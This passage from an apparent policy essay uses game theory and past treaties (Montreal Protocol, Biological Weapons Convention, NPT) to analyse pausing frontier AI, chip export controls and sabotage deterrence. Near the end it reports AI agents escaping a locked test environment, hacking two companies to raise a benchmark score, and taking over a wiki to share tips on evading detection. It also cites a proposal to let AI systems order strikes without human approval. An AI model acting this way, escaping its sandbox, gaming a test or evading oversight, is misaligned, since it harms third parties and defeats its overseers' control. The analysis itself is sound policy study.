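| 74 | 75 | 1 | 75 | 5,700 | 11,400 |
| 149 | 150 | 1 | None outside | 150 | 150 |

Barrett concludes that all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. But the middle row shows that a treaty covering half the world can achieve far more than one covering all of it. The countries outside such a treaty get nearly all the benefit, however, so every country would rather stay out.

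Karp and Simon (2012) argue that this pessimism comes from the particular formulas economists had used, and they identify conditions under which a large group of countries can sustain a treaty even when the gains are large. In their analysis, cheaper cooperation can also increase membership, whereas in Barrett's it shrinks the treaty. Barrett's result therefore shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't prove that every ambitious treaty will stay small.

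### Can states threaten to punish each other?

In the repeated games discussed earlier, a threat to race forever could keep any number of patient players careful. Barrett objects that this threat isn't credible because states can renegotiate. After a breach, they would all prefer restarting cooperation to a permanent breakdown, and a state thinking of cheating knows this.

He therefore looks for a punishment that the other states would want to carry out. Under his rule, a country that cheated has to cooperate for a time while the others do not. In the simplest version of the model, this works for at most 1 + c/b countries. With the numbers from the five-country example, the limit is again two.

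This punishment always works for two players. In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory that went fast for a year would have to work safely the next year while its rival went fast. The rival would get 8 that year instead of 6, so it would have no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat would get 8 and then 2, instead of 6 and 6, so cheating would not be worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. This punishment requires slightly more patience than a permanent race, for which 0.4 was enough, but it is easier to believe.

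A pact between the United States and China thus looks more promising than one that depends on a dozen equal powers. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members, as a small agreement that succeeded. The countries that gave up hunting seals at sea received a share of the skins the others took on land.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that if a treaty can stop states from leaving, it will also stop them from cheating. The most a cheating state can do is behave as if it had never joined, so a punishment large enough to deter leaving is large enough to deter any breach. This is reasonable if states can see what the others do, as his model assumes, but cheating, unlike leaving, can be done in secret.

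### How a treaty can attract more members

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified them. In the five-country example, a rule that all five must join would give each country a choice between 11 with a treaty and nothing without one. But if one country refused, the other four would do better to drop the rule and go ahead without that country. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that the minimum usually helps countries coordinate and does little to stop free riding.

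Trade restrictions can make staying out of a treaty less attractive. Suppose each member refuses to trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.4 per member. This example ignores the members' own losses.

| Members already in the treaty | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 | 5.2 |
| Three | 8 | 7.8 |
| Four | 11 | 10.4 |

The treaty stays small if it has two members, but once it has three, the other two countries want to join. A rule that the treaty takes effect only with four members would help countries get past this point, because a country that signed would lose nothing if too few others did. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) finds that a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation when the treaty also requires a minimum number of members to take effect. If the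 threat works, nobody has to restrict trade. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) adds that linking trade to cooperation creates a coordination game at best, so countries can still get stuck in the bad outcome.

Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which can make the threat hard to believe. Payments avoid this problem, but each rich country would rather leave the others to provide the money. Barrett thinks payments alone do little to increase the cooperation that identical countries can sustain. Payments are more useful for bringing in a country that has less to gain from the treaty or cannot afford to comply. They can also make it fairer to threaten such a country with sanctions.

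### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used all of these devices. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans.

Industrial countries had little reason to defect. Barrett estimated that the benefits of a ban to each of them so far exceeded the costs that each would have wanted one even if no other country followed. Developing countries had more reason to stay out, since they had less money and growing demand for refrigeration. Factories could also move to countries outside the treaty and export from there.

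According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, the protocol's members may not trade the controlled chemicals with a non-member unless they find that it is following the rules anyway. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person got extra time to comply, and since 1990 a fund has helped them pay for the change. Every country had ratified the protocol by 2009.

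The trade threat was credible because, without trade restrictions, production would have shifted to outsiders, and the members would have lost business without saving much ozone. When Russia threatened not to comply, the others warned that they might restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked. He contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, whose negotiators concentrated on emission targets and gave little thought to enforcement. Trade sanctions would have been much harder to use there, because producing almost anything releases greenhouse gases.

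The ozone layer has been recovering since 2000. Wang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, that the 2025 hole over Antarctica was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, and the World Meteorological Organization expects a full recovery within decades. But the Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that rising emissions of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the recovery by up to a decade.

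The Montreal Protocol succeeded, and it changed the incentives of reluctant countries. But success was easier than it may look, because the richest countries already wanted to act and manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Manufacturers replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete ozone but trap a lot of heat, so members agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

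The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action against itself.

The United States had little to gain by defecting from the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had ended the country's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. The United States already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and biological weapons might have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

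The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but the West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

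The detection lag was about 14 years, from the start of the treaty to Pasechnik's defection. In the earlier example, even patient laboratories, with a discount factor of 0.9, would keep cooperating only if the lag were no more than eight years. Detection alone would not have been enough, because the treaty gave members no penalty they could be sure of imposing on a superpower.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a similar programme until he toured their old sites in 1991. If many of his colleagues believed the same, the lack of inspection made cheating safer and also made honest restraint by the other side impossible to recognise. In 2001 the United States nevertheless rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

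Most members have probably kept their promise, but most had little use for biological weapons anyway. The better test is the Soviet Union, which wanted them and which the treaty failed to restrain.

### When biologists paused their own work

Scientists have sometimes paused risky research without a treaty. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

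As far as is known, researchers kept to the pause, although a laboratory that ignored it could have published first. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew each other, and several of those with the most to gain had signed the letter. A scientist who broke the pause would have risked their reputation and funding. The pause also lasted only about seven months, so nobody had to give up a discovery for good.

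Later pauses relied more on research funders. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers paused work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. The US government withheld funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017, then began reviewing them case by case. Neither pause bound scientists who had other funders.

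One determined person can also ignore a consensus. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although leading scientists had called such attempts irresponsible. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others but came too late to prevent the births.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought making one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

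In the case of mirror life, defecting would bring little benefit. A mirror bacterium has no known use worth the danger, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building a living cell. The researchers who gave up their projects lost some years of work, but no company had to give up its main business, and no state had to give up a weapon it relied on. Mirror life is therefore a good case for stopping early, before anyone has invested enough to resist.

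### Sharing knowledge with states that agree not to race

In Stafford and Trager's "IAEA solution", a leader shares older discoveries with a laggard that stops its own research. They named it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not making weapons.

The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet drafts would have banned the spread of nuclear weapons while offering little in return. Several countries that might have built a bomb within a few years objected, and the superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

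It is hard to tell how much of this was due to shared technology, because many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of the same studies finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, because the United States also helped countries that stayed outside it.

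For AI, both sides could gain by defecting. The leader could stop sharing its discoveries, but the laggard would then rejoin the race. The laggard would like to accept the discoveries while researching in secret. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see this research unless it causes an accident. The bargain can still hold if the final breakthrough is probably far off or if accidents are likely and damaging, because the laggard would then expect to lose more than it gained from secret research.

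In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at fixed intervals. This can work too, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing left to share. The laggard can't distinguish that from cheating, so the agreement collapses.

Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to sustain. In the earlier example, where the bargain worked only at a gap of two discoveries, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If losing lowers it by only 1, the bargain doesn't work at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to keep sharing. Cash payments can sometimes work too, mainly when discoveries come slowly, because the laggard then has less reason to fear that the payments will soon stop.

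As a safety measure, the bargain is seriously limited because it removes only one of two racers. This halves the expected number of accidents in the model, but the leader carries on towards the breakthrough. The laggard must also accept that it will lose, whereas non-nuclear states in 1968 could no longer be first because others had already built the bomb. A government that thinks its rival will use transformative AI to dominate it may not see shared technology as enough compensation. Stafford and Trager suggest that a total ban may be better for the most dangerous research.

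### A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The ban would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had a reliable way to make superintelligence safe. People could keep using existing AI systems.

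The full draft of the agreement (2025) limits the number of calculations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², it needs no permission.

The upper limit on training compute is lower than what companies had already used for some models in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

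Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running constantly at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could make little progress with today's methods.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years, 4 × 10²¹ operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁴, and the same 16 chips could perform them in three days. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable, which is probably its most controversial part.

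Three kinds of actor could gain by defecting:

| Who might defect | What it could gain | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| A member with a secret project | A lead over everyone who stopped | Inspectors, monitored chips and informers |
| The United States or China, openly | A head start with the chips it already has | The other's return to the race, and fear of superintelligence itself |
| A state outside the agreement | Progress while the leaders wait | A ban on selling it AI chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and stronger measures |

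The ban on selling chips resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rule. Because few companies can make advanced chips, members could target the ban far more precisely than they could target trade restrictions in a climate treaty. The ban would also protect what the members were trying to achieve, but it would do less against a state that already had plenty of chips or could make its own.

It is harder to stop one of the two main powers from leaving openly. The draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that left could resume AI development quickly, as Scher and colleagues admit. Destroying the chips and the factories might force that country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also deprive everyone of today's AI.

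The United States and China would also control how the agreement adapts. A technical body could lower the training limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could therefore let the limits become outdated as methods improved, without breaking any rule.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and think leaders would act if they understood the danger. If both governments believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, the agreement would work much as the ozone treaty did among rich countries, because each would already want to stop. If only one believed it, the other would still see a reason to race.

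### Where the comparisons fail

The size of that prize is the biggest difference between superintelligence and the earlier cases. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could hope for a larger share of the refrigerant market. In the five-country example, a country gained 1 by leaving a full treaty, and a trade loss of 1.6 was enough to stop it. If leaving also brought a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 100, the trade loss would have to be more than 11. Sanctions might also come too late if the winner became so powerful that it no longer needed to trade. States that expect the first superintelligence to bring only a modest advantage, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, have more reason to be encouraged by past treaties.

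Several of those treaties were easier to keep because there were substitutes for what they banned. Refrigerator makers switched chemicals, and the United States could give up germ weapons because it kept nuclear ones. Superintelligence has partial substitutes. Existing models can do a great deal of useful work, and the draft agreement allows exemptions for activities such as medicine and self-driving cars. This might satisfy many businesses and most countries. But nothing obvious would replace superintelligence for a government that wanted military dominance, or for a company whose value depends on building it first.

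The cases also differ in how much harm a single holdout can do. If half the world stops using CFCs, the ozone layer gets roughly half the benefit. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, but many people consider it a success. If one superintelligence could cause a global disaster, a treaty with that record would be a failure. Having only a few countries in the race is therefore less of an advantage than in Barrett's model, because a pact between the two leaders would only delay superintelligence unless it also stopped the next country. Scher and colleagues guess that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

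A shared danger can sometimes enforce a treaty by itself. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, discusses an experiment in which six players each received €40 and together had to contribute €120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, each had a 90 percent chance of losing their remaining money. Five of ten groups fell short, but the players were not allowed to talk. Barrett shows that a treaty would have prevented this. If one player refused to join, the other five would do best to contribute €84 between them, leaving the refuser to pay the missing €36 or probably lose everything. A refuser who paid would keep €4, compared with €20 as a member.

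This works because everyone knows exactly where the threshold is. Barrett finds that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be makes little difference, but uncertainty about what triggers it usually destroys the coordination. Each country then thinks its own contribution changes the risk only slightly, and is again tempted to leave the effort to others.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. A treaty can set a limit of 10²⁴ operations so that inspectors can tell when a state has broken the rules, but a government may still believe that systems only become dangerous far above that limit.

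## Pressure on a rival that refuses to agree

A state may refuse an agreement because it expects to win the race or expects the agreement to make it lose. Other states can try to change its mind with a threat, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions.

Suppose refusing is worth G more to a rival than complying. The other side threatens a harm h, which the rival expects with probability p if it refuses and with probability m if it complies. The rival does better to comply only if

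(p − m)h ≥ G.

If G is 2 and h is 5, the rival must believe that refusing makes the harm at least 40 percentage points more likely. If it thinks the harm is 90 percent likely whether or not it refuses, it has no reason to comply, even if h is 5,000. Increasing the threatened harm therefore can't replace a believable promise to stop if the rival complies.

The value of p depends on what the threatener would want to do once the rival has refused and the threat has failed. In the repeated two-laboratory game, the threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival. If punishing the rival took 3 from the threatener's payoff and added only 1, the rival would suspect a bluff.

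If the benefit were 4, the threat would be credible, but the threatener would gain by punishing even a rival that complied. Chip controls have this problem because they help the country that imposes them win the race. A threat to bomb data centres is hard to believe because the attacker would badly want to avoid carrying it out.

### Trading throttling for pacing

In October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States seek a mutual deal and be prepared to throttle Chinese AI progress to get one. In effect, the United States would give up throttling in exchange for Chinese pacing.

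Roussel and colleagues' model of a leader and a laggard helps to show why the offer and the threat might both be necessary. As before, C measures how much worse a disaster is than losing, and a racing winner causes a disaster 15 percent of the time. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead and could widen the gap to 0.2 by throttling the laggard. If the leader pauses, the laggard pauses too when

P ≥ P′(0.85 − 0.15C),

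where P is its chance of winning if it pauses and P′ is its chance if it races. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this gives the following results:

| What the leader does | Gap if the laggard pauses | Gap if the laggard races | Lowest C at which the laggard pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies no pressure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Throttles whatever the laggard does | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Throttles only if the laggard races | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
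| Lets the laggard catch up if it pauses, without a threat | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lets it catch up if it pauses and throttles it if it races | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The same throttling makes the laggard more willing to pause if pausing would end the throttling, and less willing if the throttling would continue regardless. The offer to let the laggard catch up does more to persuade it than the threat does. But a government that considers losing as bad as a disaster has a C of 0, and in this example only the offer and the threat together would persuade it to pause.

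The laggard would refuse a deal that gave it no chance of coming first unless C was above about 5.7. More throttling would not change that figure, because even a small chance of winning is better than none. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that threats cannot make China accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

China may need less persuading than expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that an enforced tie would favour China because it is currently losing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, agrees that China is behind and wants arms control partly for that reason, but says China also intends to cheat. If so, that would justify stricter inspection more than bigger threats.

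Others in Beijing may distrust the whole idea. A columnist reports in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) that he mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### How much can chip controls hurt?

The United States would slow China down mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its best chip of the previous generation. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called it six times better than the best chip then available to China.

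In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated the effect of strict enforcement, in which the United States would stop chip smuggling, control Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres and withdraw the H200 licences. In 2027 the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China expanded its own chip production. The threat may therefore be strongest in the next year or two.

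A Cold War committee called CoCom ran similar controls from 1949 to 1994. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on which technologies to deny the Soviet bloc, including computers and machine tools. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet military catch up faster than expected in its use of integrated circuits.

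The members had trouble controlling their own companies. In 1987 American analysts discovered unusually quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. The list of controlled goods also kept growing, which made the controls harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to defect.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can use such technology well, so the same controls would probably hold China back less. China also has ways around them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, along with six other organisations in Southeast Asia.

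The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival despite a delay of two to five years. The same delay could matter much more in a race that both sides expected to end within five years, and might give them time to negotiate. CoCom's record is therefore more encouraging for a government that wants a deal soon than for one that hopes to stay ahead indefinitely.

### Winning or bargaining?

A government that uses export controls to bargain must be willing to lift them, while one that wants to win the race has reason to keep them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* takes the second position and calls for a ban on all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* would instead allow exports of better chips as China's own chips improve, keeping the American advantage constant.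 Neither policy gives China a reason to slow down, because neither depends on how fast China develops AI.

The example from Roussel and colleagues' model shows why a leader might prefer trying to win over making a deal. If the leader uses controls to slow a racing laggard and stays careful itself, it wins 62 percent of the time. A deal that let the laggard catch up would lower that to 50 percent but remove the danger. The leader is better off with the deal only if its C is above about 2.2, so a less worried government would keep its controls and its lead.

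The case for slowing down can also become a case for tighter export controls. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The reasoning, as Rhodium Group explains it, is that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to require speed limits, the United States can safely obey them only if China slows down too.

China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Other Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that Americans for and against a slowdown both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’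 is not real conflict*). These statements may be partly a bargaining position. But if Chinese leaders believe them, they expect controls whatever China does, so m is close to p and the threat has little effect.

The United States has already traded relief from export controls, but for revenue rather than a rival's agreement. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. It raised its share to 25 percent for Nvidia's H200 chip. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

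On 30 October 2025, Washington suspended a rule against exports to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. In return, Beijing paused new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics (TBPN Digest, *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze*, 2025). China can therefore retaliate if the United States tries to slow it down, which makes an American threat to do so less credible.

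In these trades, the United States received money and minerals rather than slower AI development. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) had warned against this kind of bargain, giving the example of trading advanced chips for larger purchases of American soybeans. Critics of the H200 sale argued in The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) that the United States got little in return for chips China did not want.

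Such deals can also weaken later threats. ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chipmaking machines, makes nearly 30 percent of its sales in China. Bauerle Danzman asks why the Dutch should keep giving up business to enforce controls when Washington sells exemptions from them. She adds that officials cannot easily trade away restrictions that have gone through a formal rule-making process. This makes a threat to impose restrictions more credible, but it also makes a promise to lift them less credible unless the rule itself states what would end them.

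In November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, Washington moved back towards pressure with a rule closing the loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely commit neither to deals nor to strict controls, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House.

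Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would keep safety talks out of the economic contest. She wants each government to understand the other's fears and precautions well enough that neither uses suspicion as an excuse to speed up. This separation keeps safety from looking like a pretext for containment, but it also gives up economic leverage. The approach therefore seems better suited to exchanging information than to securing a slowdown that requires sacrifice.

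### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The leader can threaten the laggard with chip controls. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a threat that either side could make, which is to sabotage the other's AI project. They argued that a superpower would not let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and would threaten anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre to prevent it. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A later essay in AI Frontiers argues that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse towards sabotage into deterrence.

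Suppose a state believes that a rival's project has probability x of giving the rival dominance, which would cost the state L. An attack would stop the project with probability f and would cost the state K, mainly through retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

fxL > K.

If L is 100, K is 30 and an attack is certain to succeed, the state gains by attacking once x is above 30 percent. But x is a matter of opinion, so the red line is unclear. If the project's owner puts x at 10 percent and its rival puts it at 40 percent, the owner may provoke an attack without realising it has crossed a line. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI, which increases the risk of miscalculation.

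A developer could weaken the threat of attack by spreading its computing over more sites. If this halved an attacker's chance of success, x would have to reach 60 percent before an attack was worthwhile. With f below 0.3, an attack would never be worthwhile. The developer could also keep copies of its model elsewhere and resume work on whatever chips survived.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence as promising, but they expect it to slow AI progress, not stop it for good. They also warn that it could lead to military escalation. They think deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects were so resistant to cyberattack that only missile strikes remained as a threat. A state would be more reluctant to launch a missile strike than a cyberattack, and the rival would be more likely to respond with force.

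The threat also depends on how much a rival's dominance would harm the loser. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other's weapons. If he is right, this harm, L, is smaller than MAIM assumes, so an attack is less likely to be worthwhile.

### Data centres as hostages

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a version of this threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China would make themselves vulnerable on purpose. Under the plan, the two countries would also delay superintelligence until 2040 and make AI research public.

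Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains how the threat would work. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also run only while they received encrypted permission from the other. A country that detected a breach would withhold permission and destroy the other's data centres. This would make f high and replace a guess about x with agreed rules.

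The threat would have to work very quickly. The plan halts software progress from about 2030 but lets the stock of computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's analysis uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes a runaway burst of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Even an inspection system that caught every breach within a few days might be too slow.

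The main worry in Forethought's paper is that a country would not carry out its threat to destroy a rival's data centres after a breach. Fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, because the United States could then destroy China's. China would then be further behind, because the United States would have more chips in storage and its advantage in computing power would rise from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

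One solution, published by Forethought, is to let highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop the system after a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that vulnerable data centres would tempt each side to seize or destroy the other's first. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack don't create this temptation. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both would have to agree.

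A proposal from Forethought would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly, so that a broken agreement would release less computing power at once. Software advances leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, so this plan would need better security. But it would rely less on a threat that governments might be unwilling to carry out.

### When pressure makes a laggard race

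Pressure can make a laggard both less able to race and more afraid of losing. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a laggard gambles on unsafe technology when enmity multiplied by the performance of its cruder technology is large. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and performance is 0.4, for a product of 0.2. If mild controls cut performance to 0.3 but raised enmity to 0.8, the product would rise to 0.24 and the laggard would be closer to gambling. If severe controls cut performance to 0.1, the product would fall to 0.08 even with enmity at 0.8.

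Severe controls might therefore restrain a laggard that mild ones would provoke, but only while they remain effective. Just Security warns that broad chip bans may drive China to innovate and build its own manufacturing capability. If that happens within a few years, the United States will face a rival that is as able to race as before and has more reason to fear losing.

Pressure is more likely to produce restraint if it comes with a deal that the laggard prefers to racing under pressure, and if inspectors can confirm the steps that would end the pressure. The leader also has to fear a disaster enough to give up part of its lead. Otherwise, the laggard has good reason to expect the chip controls to continue whatever it signs, and its best response is to build its own chips and keep racing.

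## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

In 2026, several leading AI companies asked for rules that would slow themselves as well as their competitors, whereas chip controls and threats of sabotage are ways to slow only others. None of the companies offered to hold back for long on its own, and early that year Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop even if others didn't.

Anthropic had made that promise in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) removed the commitment in the version it released on 24 February.

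Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as the reason for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

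In the two-laboratory example, the 2023 promise could have left Anthropic with a payoff of 2 while a rival got 8. In Gan's model, a laboratory that holds back alone can even make its rivals speed up. But Anthropic's argument is weaker when its own model is the danger. The promise applied when a Claude model was too capable for its safeguards, and stopping at that point removes one source of danger whatever other laboratories do.

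In June Anthropic called for an option to pause. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Because this pledge is conditional, the company gives up nothing until somebody can verify what the others are doing.

### A summer of security incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. The agents then hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its model training.

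A week later, more than 1,200 laboratory employees released a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for tools to pace "automated AI development" in particular, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company but, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". By 4 August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures and the support of at least one congressman, Josh Gottheimer, who called for mandatory rules in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

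In September it emerged that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to share tips on evading detection. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes these events as the background to the essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September.

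### What Amodei proposed

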